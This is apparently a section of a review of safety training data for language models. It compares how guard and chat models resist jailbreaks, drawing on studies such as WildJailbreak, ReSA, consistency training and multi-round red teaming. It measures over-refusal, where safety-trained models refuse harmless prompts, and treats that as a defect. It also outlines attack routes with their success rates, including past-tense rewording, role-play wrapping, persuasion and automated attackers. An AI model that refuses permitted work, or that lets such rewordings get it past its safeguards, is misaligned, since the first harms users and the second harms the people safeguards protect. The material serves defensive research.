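### Showing the model the same examples again

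Repeating examples adds nothing to a set's coverage, but it gives the model more training. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, measured how much this extra training can help. They trained guard models that write out their reasoning before labelling a prompt or an answer as harmful. The guard was based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on data from WildGuardMix, with reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

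They scored the guards by F1 (maximum 1), which combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its harmful labels that are correct. They first trained on random subsets of the data for five passes each, then on 500 examples for 50 passes. Their results list a 500-example guard at 0.828, which must be the 50-pass run, because five passes gave only 0.746.

| Unique examples | Passes | Examples seen, counting repeats | F1 |
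|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 12,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 0.828 |
| Full dataset | 5 | – | 0.841 |

Sreedhar and colleagues emphasize that the guard trained for 50 passes over 500 examples came within 3% of the one trained on the full dataset. Comparing it with the guard trained for five passes over 5,000 examples is more informative, because both were trained on 25,000 examples in total, counting repeats, or about 780 updates in batches of 32. Compared with five passes over 500 examples, increasing the set to 5,000 raised F1 by 0.094, while increasing the passes to 50 raised it by 0.082, almost nine-tenths as much.

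Most of the rise in this dose curve could therefore have come from longer training. The left end of the curve supports this reading, because the model scored 0.774 before any of this training and slightly worse after about 80 updates on 500 examples. The main problem was too little training on those 500 examples, though anyone who saw only the first four rows of the table would probably conclude that 500 are too few.

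The remaining gap of 0.012 between repeats and new examples could be due to chance. F1 had a standard deviation of 0.016 across four random subsets of 500 examples, each used for five passes of training. The 50-pass result appears to come from a single subset, and the choice of subset could move it by more than the gap.

Some individual tests also show larger differences than the average. On answers from WildGuardMix's own test set, the guard trained on repeats scored 0.716, compared with 0.777 for the guard trained on 5,000 examples. WildGuardMix has many disguised prompts, including role play, so new examples may matter more for these than for plain requests. But on answers from JailbreakBench, another set of jailbreak tests, the guard trained on repeats scored higher, at 0.880 against 0.867. These results are too mixed to settle whether repeats are a good substitute for new examples when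 dealing with jailbreaks.

Sreedhar and colleagues present the 50-pass run as a test of limited diversity, but this is doubtful because they chose the 500 examples at random from a varied dataset with 13 harm categories. Even a category that made up 1% of the dataset would appear in such a sample more than 99% of the time. The run shows that a small, varied set can be enough with sufficient training, but it is little evidence about a small, narrow one.

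This also helps to explain why repeats did so much worse in *Rapid Response*. The guard there had one example of each attack style, and repeating that example couldn't show it which parts of the prompt belonged to the style and which to the particular request. With 500 varied examples, the model can compare many prompts and find what the harmful ones have in common. Repeats seem to help a model learn what its examples already contain, so they help more when the examples contain more to learn.

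Repetition could still be riskier for a chat model than for a guard. A chat model trained 50 times on the same refusals might memorize them or refuse too readily, and a guard's F1 score does not directly measure either problem. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may have protected this guard from memorizing because it ties each label to an explanation. They did not test this by repeating the experiment with a guard that gives only a label.

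Repeating only the difficult examples may help slightly. Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guard label each training prompt four times, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They treated prompts with two or three correct labels as difficult, added extra copies of these to the full dataset and trained for a second round. F1 rose from 0.841 to 0.848. The gain is small, and the second round of training may have contributed to it, but adding more random examples had already stopped helping by then. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the average score, so the benefit also depends on the training method.

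### Removing near-duplicates

If near-duplicates add little, a developer can delete them and lose almost nothing. The usual procedure embeds every prompt, clusters the embeddings and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair within a cluster. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.95, it keeps one prompt and drops the other.

The clustering step saves time because the program then compares only prompts in the same group. A million prompts make about 500 billion pairs, but if they are split into 1,000 equal groups, only about 500 million of those pairs are within groups. However, the program misses near-duplicates that fall in different groups.

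With safety data, this procedure can also remove examples that the model needs. If the embedding mainly reflects topic, the program may drop a disguised request as a copy of the plain one, which reduces the set's coverage of attack styles. It may also drop one prompt from a harmful and harmless pair that differ by a single word, though such pairs are particularly good for teaching a model where the boundary lies. A careful developer would compare only prompts with the same label and attack style.

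Deduplication changes the proportions of a set as well as its size. If fraud requests are more repetitive than others, removing near-duplicates reduces fraud's share, which makes the set more balanced. The model also gets less training on the smaller set unless the developer adds more passes through the data. An experiment that compares a model's robustness before and after deduplication needs to account for both the changed proportions and the reduced training.

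The filter in *SEA-Guard*, which describes guard models for Southeast Asian languages, instead drops examples that are easy to label from their words alone. To find them, the method calculates, for each word v and label y (safe or harmful),

$$w_v = p(v,y)\,\log\frac{p(v,y)}{p(v)\,p(y)}$$

where p(v) is the share of examples that contain the word, p(y) is the share with the label, and p(v,y) is the share with both. Suppose half of the examples are harmful. A word that appears in 2% of all examples, every one of them harmful, gets a weight of 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014, for the harmful label. A word that is equally common in safe and harmful examples gets zero. A word that appears only in harmful examples but is 200 times rarer gets about 0.00007, so the method concentrates on common giveaways.

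The classifier predicts each prompt's label by combining the weights of its words, ignoring their order. The program then drops the 0.2% of examples whose correct label the classifier predicts most confidently, recalculates the weights and repeats. It stops when the remaining labels are hard to predict from words alone, or after 100 rounds. Cutting a million examples per language to 870,000 would take about 70 rounds.

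Although *SEA-Guard* calls this deduplication, the filter doesn't compare examples with one another. It would keep two identical prompts if they contained no telltale words, and drop a unique prompt that contained several.

The same project also adds near-duplicates. A language model paraphrased each prompt several times, and another check kept only the paraphrases with the same meaning. The researchers paired these with the original answer so that the guard would respond to meaning instead of particular words. Paraphrases repeat a meaning in new words, so adding them doesn't conflict with the filter, which targets examples that repeat the same words and sentence forms. If a model relies on surface wording, paraphrases should weaken that reliance, while examples that repeat the wording should strengthen it.

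Between 200,000 and 600,000 training examples per language, the guard's accuracy did not rise steadily, but it improved substantially at a million. The filtered set of 870,000 worked about as well as the full million. This suggests that the 130,000 dropped examples contributed little, but the researchers did not test whether dropping 130,000 at random would have done just as little harm.

This comparison measured accuracy on ordinary safety tests, not resistance to attack. The researchers attacked their finished guards by changing the spacing within prompts and found them more robust than two rival guards, but they did not run this attack on guards trained with and without the filter. The experiment shows that filtering saved some training with no obvious loss of accuracy, but not whether it affected resistance to attack.

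### Different prompts, the same refusal

A training set with very few repeated prompts can still have very repetitive answers. If 50,000 different prompts all have the answer "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the model is trained on the same sentence every time.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* measured this repetition in about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets and one general dataset. The table shows the entropy of the tokens and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct. If the entropies are in bits, 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, as with harm categories.

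| Source of answers | Entropy | Effective number of tokens | Distinct two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 580 | 4.8% |
| Tülu 3 safety data | 10.05 | 1,060 | 10.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 2,210 | 15.2% |
| General instructions | 12.05 | 4,240 | 20.5% |

WildJailbreak's answers have an effective vocabulary about a seventh the size of that in general answers, even though its prompts include a wide range of disguises. The gap is smaller for the other two safety datasets. Safety answers were also easier for the models to predict, on average, than general ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had memorized standard refusals.

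The researchers argue that this repetition causes over-refusal. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct declined to help a student who asked how to "smash" an exam. To test the idea, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on sets of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data. The model refused 63% of harmless prompts from XSTest when the set contained no safety data, 84% when the share was 40%, and 97% when the set was all safety data. The increase was uneven, with a dip when the share was between 50% and 70%.

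This is weak evidence that repetitive answers in particular caused the rise in refusals of harmless prompts. The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not how repetitive the refusals were, and because the total was fixed, every added safety example replaced a general one. Having fewer ordinary answers or more refusals could have produced the same rise. Also, a model fine-tuned on no safety data refused 63% of harmless prompts, which suggests that the measure was counting something besides learned refusals.

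Training examples alone don't determine how a model behaves. In a separate experiment, a term was added to the training loss that acts on how the model's internal activations vary. The share of XSTest prompts the model handled correctly rose from 51% to 86%, and its score on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts, rose from 78% to 89%. If repetitive refusals did cause the original problem, this change in the training method largely offset it without new answers.

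Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn about varied prompts even when its answers are repetitive. In the fixed-refusal experiment in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, models that learned a single refusal also gave it to new harmful prompts. Guard classifiers are an even more extreme case because every harmful prompt has the same label, yet the guard in *Rapid Response* improved greatly with more unique prompts. That guard also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts, so it had to learn which prompts deserved the label. A chat model trained on many refusals and few harmless counterexamples has less need to make that distinction, so this imbalance, rather than the wording of the refusals, might explain over-refusal.

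Some developers vary the refusals anyway. The mixture-of-experts method used a language model to write different refusals for its training prompts, so that the trained model would not overfit to one template. An experiment could test whether varied refusals improve robustness by pairing the same prompts with either one refusal or many, keeping the harmless examples and training steps the same, and measuring both over-refusal and attack success.

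## Does training on some attack styles protect against others?

A developer needs examples of fewer attack styles if learning to refuse one style, such as role-play, also teaches a model to refuse others, such as encoded requests or persuasive arguments. Without this carryover, each style would need its own examples, and attackers could use any style the developer had missed. Earlier experiments found that some protection carries over. In *Rapid Response*, the guard blocked altered versions of its training styles, though less well than the originals. Training on Egida made attacks in held-out styles less successful, but in TRIDENT's style ablation, training on past-tense requests gave no protection against persona attacks.

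A simple calculation shows how much transfer is enough. Suppose there are S equally common styles and training covers k of them. Attacks succeed at rate b before training, and at rate f afterwards in the styles that training covers. If a share t of that improvement carries over to the other styles, the average attack success rate is

$$A(k) = f + (1-t)(b-f)\left(1-\frac{k}{S}\right)$$

Suppose there are 100 attack styles, and training on a style lowers its attack success rate from b = 60% to f = 5%. To bring the average success rate across all styles down to 10%, a developer must cover 91 styles if none of this improvement carries over to the others, 82 if half does, and 10 if nine-tenths does. Partial transfer therefore saves little work until it is nearly complete. An attacker who finds an uncovered style also does better than the average. If half of the improvement carries over, attacks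 in that style still succeed 32.5% of the time, however many other styles the training set includes.

The calculation treats t as fixed, but in practice it differs between pairs of styles. It may also rise as a training set gains styles, because a model trained on many disguises may learn to recognize the underlying request. Much of the case for variety depends on this increase.

### Collecting tactics from real conversations

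In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to cover many attack styles, using attacks that ordinary users had tried rather than inventing their own. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for exchanges that a moderation tool had flagged, and kept the prompts that a lightly safety-trained model answered harmfully, about 16,850 in total. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then extracted the plain request from every prompt, labelled the known tactics and described any new ones.

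GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of tactics, or roughly six per prompt. Grouping tactics with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct tactics, including the use of humor to make a request seem harmless. The two collections had 2,526 and 3,903 tactics when grouped separately, so only about 740 seem to occur in both. This small overlap suggests that a third collection would add many new tactics, though a looser similarity threshold would give fewer tactics and probably more overlap.

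To make training data, Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each plain request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. For harmful requests, they filtered out rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 examples in four parts.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised | 82,728 | 78,706 |

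The plain harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in wording or subject. The disguised harmless prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. Each disguised harmful prompt comes with the refusal GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain version of that prompt.

### What each part contributed

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, with 50,000 from each of its four parts. They repeated the training with some parts left out. The first three columns of results give attack success rates on plain requests from HarmBench, on new WildJailbreak attacks, and on DAN's human-written jailbreak templates. The last column gives the share of disguised harmless prompts that the model refused.

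| Parts used in training | Plain requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Plain and disguised harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
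| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful prompts taught the model to refuse plain requests, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 58% of the time. It reduced the success of those attacks by less than a fifth as much as training on disguised harmful prompts did. Protection carried over better in the other direction. Training on disguised harmful prompts alone cut the success of plain requests from 59% to 32%, half the reduction that plain harmful prompts brought. A model trained this way could refuse an elaborate jailbreak and still answer a harmful request made openly, probably because it had learned to recognize the disguise instead of the harm.

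The over-refusal figures support this explanation, since the same model refused 55% of disguised harmless prompts. Its tendency to refuse prompts that looked like WildJailbreak attacks also gave little protection against other attack styles. DAN attacks succeeded against it 44% of the time, about as often as against the model trained only on plain prompts. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the training data cut the DAN success rate to 16%, although none of the added examples called for a refusal. When a disguise no longer predicts whether to refuse, the model has to judge the request inside it, and that skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar disguises.

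The number of examples probably doesn't explain this improvement. If each part of the training data kept its 50,000 examples, the model trained on both kinds of disguised prompt saw as many examples as the model trained on both kinds of harmful prompt. But DAN attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the first model and 37% against the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, but 21 points is a large gap to attribute to chance.

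Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on older public safety data that included DAN prompts. DAN attacks then succeeded 27% of the time, while WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 68% of the time. Protection carried over much better from WildJailbreak to DAN than from the older data to WildJailbreak. This difference could come from WildJailbreak's wider range of disguises or from the answers in the training data. Much of the older data came from preference pairs, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. Plain requests succeeded more often after training on the older data (66%) than with no safety data (59%).

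"WildTeaming at Scale" tested the effect of dataset size by mixing different amounts of WildJailbreak with 150,000 general examples. Each model's score averaged the share of harmful prompts that drew no harmful answer and the share of harmless prompts that it did not refuse. As few as 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a clear difference, but scores above 95% took up to 60,000, including both plain and disguised prompts. The paper concludes that scale matters, but larger subsets would also have covered more tactics. If a quarter of each subset were disguised harmful prompts, with an average of 4.5 tactics each drawn evenly from all 5,688, a subset of 2,000 would include about a third of the tactics and one of 60,000 would include nearly all of them.

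These results come from an old model, and WildJailbreak has not always helped since then. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, replacing WildJailbreak and the rest of a recipe's safety data made small models harder to jailbreak.

### One source or several?

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined a mixture of attack sources with a new response format. Each response in its dataset, ReSA, begins with a short summary of what the model would say if it complied. The model then checks this summary against safety policies and either answers or refuses. The developer can show the user only the final answer. The rationale is that harm disguised in a request is usually obvious in the answer.

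About 63,000 of ReSA's 80,000 prompts come from WildJailbreak. Three automated attack methods generated the other 17,000 from both harmful and harmless requests. PAIR has a language model revise each attack in response to the target's replies, PAP uses persuasion, and GPTFuzzer varies human-written templates.

Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways and attacked each version with requests from StrongREJECT. The table gives attack success rates as labelled by Llama Guard. The average also includes plain requests and a set of PAIR prompts written against another model.

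| Attack | Added in the full mixture? | Untrained | Ordinary answers, 262,000 from WildJailbreak | New answers, 63,000 from WildJailbreak | New answers, full mixture of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 89% | 72% | 54% | 28% |
| PAP | Yes | 61% | 31% | 25% | 5% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 81% | 1% | 31% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM | No | 91% | 45% | 26% | 15% |
| TAP | No | 83% | 59% | 26% | 14% |
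| DeepInception | No | 63% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Average of eight tests | | 69% | 35% | 25% | 10% |

With prompts from WildJailbreak alone, training on the new answers reduced average attack success from 35% to 25% with less than a quarter as many examples. The format may not explain all of the improvement, because Cao and colleagues also had newer models write the answers and filtered out examples with inconsistent reasoning. The new answers also didn't help against every attack. GPTFuzzer succeeded 31% of the time against the model trained on 63,000 examples, compared with 1% after ordinary training, although Cao and colleagues describe that model as better against every attack method.

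Adding the three other sources brought the average down to 10%. The training set also grew by about a quarter, but that probably mattered little, since 500 ReSA examples gave protection comparable to the whole dataset. Attack success fell by 20 to 28 percentage points for the three added styles (PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer) and by about 11 points for ReNeLLM and TAP, which were in neither training set. Some protection therefore carried over to new attacks, though TAP may have been an easier case because, like PAIR, it has a language model refine its attacks against the target.

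The GPTFuzzer result also suggests that a style may need few examples. The mixture included only 355 harmful and 424 harmless GPTFuzzer prompts, yet the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 2%. The PAIR and PAP examples may have contributed to the drop.

To fully separate the effect of the format from that of the mixture, an experimenter would also have to train on all 80,000 prompts with ordinary answers. Without that result, the evidence does not rule out that the mixture helps only when the model reasons before answering. Cao and colleagues did train on the same full mixture with another reasoning format, in which the model checks the prompt instead of its intended answer. Across two kinds of attack, both represented in the training data, the success rate averaged 10%, only modestly higher than the 7% for ReSA's format.

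Changing the training method had a larger effect. Using the full set of prompts for RL instead of SFT cut average attack success on the Qwen model from 10% to under 2%. Llama Guard both provided the reward during training and judged the answers afterwards, which could have exaggerated the improvement. But with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the rate still fell from 4.5% to 0.7%.

### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

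Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from the idea that the text wrapped around a harmful request should make no difference to the answer. Their main method takes a plain request that the model already refuses and records the refusal. It then wraps the request in an attack and trains the model to give the same refusal, by minimizing

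$$-\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}\right)$$

Here y_plain is the answer the model gave to the plain request before this training. Nobody has to write a refusal, and if the developer's rules change, the model can generate fresh training answers that follow the new rules.

Another version of the method compares the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes at each layer while reading a prompt. It minimizes the average squared distance

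$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\rVert^2\right]$$

where h is the activation at layer l and position t, and θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before training. The average covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. Training on all positions had made the model unstable.

The researchers wrapped HarmBench requests in role play, added text before and after them, and hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones. The harmless prompts all look harmful or resemble jailbreaks.

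| Training on wrapped prompts | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest harmless prompts answered | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Model's own refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
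| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

About a thousand examples gave strong protection, but they also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The training data had no wrapped harmless prompts as counterexamples, the same gap that caused over-refusal in WildJailbreak's ablation. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless prompts would fix this, but they did not try it.

Consistency may also matter less than the wrapped prompts themselves. Training on the same kind of prompts with refusals from an older Gemini model reduced attack success on ClearHarm to 11%. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, attack success was 4% after training on an older model's refusals and 34% after training on its own. WildJailbreak already used much the same method, pairing each disguised harmful prompt with a refusal written for the plain version.

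The method only partly replaces listing styles, because people still choose the wrappings. Irpan and colleagues tested both familiar and new wrappings but give no separate results for the new ones, so the low rates don't show how much protection carried over. The method also relies on the model refusing the plain request in the first place. Encoded requests are even harder for the activation version, because an encoding replaces the words of a request instead of surrounding them, leaving little shared text to compare.

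### Searching for variety

If many styles need their own examples, developers have to find those styles before attackers do. One way to search for them is automated red teaming, in which one language model attacks another. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat what already works, because a variation on an old attack earns the same reward as a new kind of attack. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in AutoDAN, which evolves attacks from human-written prompts. It succeeded on 89% of requests to one small open model, but it could not find a second, clearly different attack for the same request.

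In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues split red teaming into two steps. A language model first generates a wide range of attack goals, with criteria for judging success at each. The attacker then makes a series of attempts and gets a higher reward when an attempt succeeds and differs from earlier ones. The difference is scored on style, so changing the subject is not enough. The attacks became more varied and remained effective, but this result does not show whether training on them makes a model more robust.

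Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured what happens when only success earns a reward. In three separate runs, a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender trained against each other for 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker had two RL updates, and the defender then trained by DPO on up to 64 successful attacks. At regular intervals the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava compared their spread with that of the untrained attacker, using the ratio

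$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

where d_b(u) is the average embedding distance between attacks on request b after u updates of the attacker. All the attacks in each comparison have the same subject, so the distance mainly reflects wording and style.

After 12 rounds, the spread of the attacks had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting level. Over the same period, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt at a request, measured against the original defender, rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two runs the spread rose before it fell, in one case to 1.66 times its starting level, so a developer who checked only the early updates would have concluded that variety was increasing.

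The mix of styles also changed, with requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals growing from 14% of successful attacks in the first three batches of training to 63% in the last three. Requests to present the harmful content in another format, such as a summary or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%. Some runs narrowed more than others. By the final update, fictional and hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run but only 32% in another.

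Part of the measured loss may come from attacks getting longer during training, because longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training began. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the measured loss to 28–32%. Tava also decided when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the figures look more certain than they are.

Each run produced 36,864 training attacks, but the defender learned from at most 768 successful ones. Over the last three updates, the attacker succeeded against the current defender about 40% of the time, up from 4% over the first three. The narrower range of attacks may have left gaps in the defender's training, but the defender may also have fallen behind because it had so few examples. Tava did not test the defender on the neglected styles, or add a reward for variety to see whether it would prevent the loss.

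### Several attackers over several rounds

Using several attackers is another way to maintain variety. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process that uses three. DARWIN expands a pool of attack strategies by altering and combining them, JailbreakSkill refines reusable attack skills by analyzing its failures, and MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender against each other. In each round, all three attack the current model. Small trials then compare training methods and attack sources, using the same number of attacks from each source, and the most promising combinations go on to full training. An updated model replaces the current one only if it is harder to attack and has lost little of its ability to follow instructions or answer harmless prompts.

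They applied this process to four recent open-weight models. To test whether protection carried over, they used X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack and adapt it over a long conversation. They had not used X-Teaming to train the models or to choose the final ones.

| Model | Sources of attacks in training | WildJailbreak attacks, after | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
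| Qwen3.6-27B | WildJailbreak, DARWIN, JailbreakSkill | 0.5% | 80.5% | 17.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | WildJailbreak, DARWIN, MAGIC | 2.6% | 100.0% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WildJailbreak, DARWIN, JailbreakSkill | 0.7% | 98.7% | 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | WildJailbreak | 0.4% | 64.8% | 43.4% |

Average attack success on X-Teaming fell from 86% to 31%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models. This is strong evidence that protection can carry over to an unfamiliar style. The protection is still far from complete, since WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on all four models, and an attacker could do much better by switching to X-Teaming.

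Safin-1, which trained on attacks from a single source, improved least. This fits the idea that variety helps protection carry over to other attack styles, but the comparison is weak because Safin-1 also started with the lowest rate, went through only one round and had no RL.

A single source of attacks, MAGIC, was evidently enough for Qwen, which counts against a simple rule that more sources are better. With MAGIC alone, X-Teaming succeeded 17% of the time on Qwen, the same rate as with the full process. But it still succeeded 79% of the time on Ministral and 97% on DeepSeek, where MAGIC alone was evidently almost useless.

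One of the Qwen rounds allows a rough comparison between changing the source of the attacks and changing the number of examples. Zheng and colleagues first ran small trials with attacks from three sources, and one of the tests was H-CoT, an attack on a model's written reasoning. H-CoT succeeded 16% of the time after training on JailbreakSkill's attacks and 30% after training on attacks from either of the other sources. They then enlarged the JailbreakSkill set from 1,022 examples to 4,092, and the success rate rose to 26% on H-CoT and from zero to 2.3% on WildJailbreak. RL starting from the model trained on the larger set lowered the rates to 4% on H-CoT and zero on WildJailbreak.

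The choice of source appeared to help, while extra volume did not. But the researchers acknowledge that the larger run also changed the composition of the data and the number of training steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The H-CoT test had only 50 requests, so the gap between 16% and 26% is five successful attacks. The researchers also used H-CoT to choose between versions of the model, so it is a poor independent test of the finished one.

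Later rounds did not need more data than earlier ones to pass the acceptance test. For SFT, Qwen used 18,579 examples in its first round and 4,092 in its second, while DeepSeek used 8,400 in each of three rounds with a changing mix of sources. Zheng and colleagues give X-Teaming results only for the finished models, so it is unclear how much each round contributed to the protection against new attacks. All four searches ended when no further candidate passed the acceptance test, although X-Teaming still succeeded between 17% and 43% of the time. Comparing attacks from a new source at that point with an equal number of new attacks from the old sources would have tested directly whether the models needed more varied training attacks.

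## Does refusal carry over to harms, wordings, languages, personas and settings missing from training?

A safety training set can include every known attack style and still lack whole subjects, phrasings, languages, types of user or settings. A developer can safely leave these gaps only if refusal carries over to what is missing. Researchers have tested each type of gap separately, with different models and metrics, so comparisons are rough, but the differences are large. Training on eighty examples about four harms greatly improved a model's answers about fifteen others. However, leading models in 2024 often complied with harmful requests that were reworded in the past tense.

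### Harm categories

*Dialectics of Alignment* has the most detailed results by harm category. Its method, SafeMoE, adds several small sets of parameters, called experts, to a frozen language model. Each expert first learns from harmful answers in one category. A router then learns from safe answers how to combine the experts, choosing two for each token at each layer. The layer's output for an input x is

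$$h = Wx + \sum_{i\in R} w_i B_i A_i x$$

where W is the frozen model's weights, B_iA_i is the change that expert i learned, R is the pair of experts chosen and w_i is the weight given to each. The safe examples change only the router, so they can teach it which experts to combine but can't add knowledge about any harm.

The smallest version, built on Mistral-7B, used four categories for both stages: cybercrime, economic crime, drugs and weapons, and psychological harm. Its training included none of the other 15 categories in the test. Larger versions included experts trained on harmful answers from many of those 15, so only the smallest version shows what happens when training omits a category completely.

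Mistral-7B's pretraining data probably covered all 15 subjects, but the model had learned little about handling them safely. Before SafeMoE training, it answered safely 9% to 27% of the time, depending on the category. The table averages the published scores for each category.

| Safe examples per trained category | Safe answers, 4 trained categories | Safe answers, 15 other categories |
|---|---|---|
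| None (original model) | 16.1% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 74.7% | 83.4% |
| 50 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 86.2% |
| 200 | 83.5% | 87.3% |

With 20 examples in each of the four trained categories, the share of safe answers rose by 59 percentage points in those categories and by 66 in the others. This left no gap between the two groups that examples of the missing harms could have closed. Ten times as many examples added only 9 more points in the trained categories and 4 in the others.

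The untrained categories probably did better because they were easier. The drugs and weapons category scored lowest of all 19 with both 20 and 200 examples, although the router had trained on it. Repeating the experiment with a different four training categories each time would separate a category's difficulty from the effect of training on it. Some trained and untrained categories are also closely related, such as economic crime and white-collar crime. But animal abuse and copyright aren't obviously related to any of the four trained categories, and they reached 88% and 93% with 20 examples per trained category.

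The result may depend on the method. After ordinary fine-tuning on 800 safe answers, 200 from each of the same four categories, the model scored only 16% for safety in those categories and 20% in the others. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the model hadn't learned to answer safely even in the categories it trained on. Another control, which combined the router with random, untrained experts, scored 80.5% for safety in the trained categories but only 1.1 out of 10 for informativeness, so a model can appear safe by writing useless answers. SafeMoE's answers scored above 6 for informativeness in every untrained category, even with only 20 examples per trained category, so useless answers don't explain the results in the table.

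These were plain requests, not jailbreaks. The researchers ran PAIR jailbreak attacks only on versions whose experts had seen nearly all the harms, so the results don't cleanly show whether jailbreak resistance extends to new categories. In TRIDENT's category ablation, some refusal also carried over from two categories to the other twelve, but the model did better when training covered all fourteen.

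### Wordings

A person can reword a harmful request in many ways without disguising it elaborately. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version drew a harmful answer. They repeated the test with questions about the future.

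| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The attack looks stronger with twenty attempts than with one, but a single attempt still succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. The success rate also depends on which model judges the answers. The figures above used GPT-4 as the judge, and with Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 65%. Some of the o1 models' answers that were counted as harmful were too general to be much use to an attacker.

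Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons why the past tense worked better than the future tense as a jailbreak. Safety training may have included fewer requests about the past than about future or hypothetical events, which would be a gap in coverage. Or models may treat questions about history as more innocent, in which case training on more tenses would help only by correcting that assumption. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations without seeing the training data.

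The attack worked almost every time on hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment and sexual content, perhaps because requests for the latter contain words that signal harm in any tense. Golchin and Wetter found more generally that removing overtly alarming words from harmful requests made attacks much more successful, including on models released in 2025.

To see whether training could teach a model to refuse harmful requests reworded in the past tense, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training mixture.

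| Share of refusals in the data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

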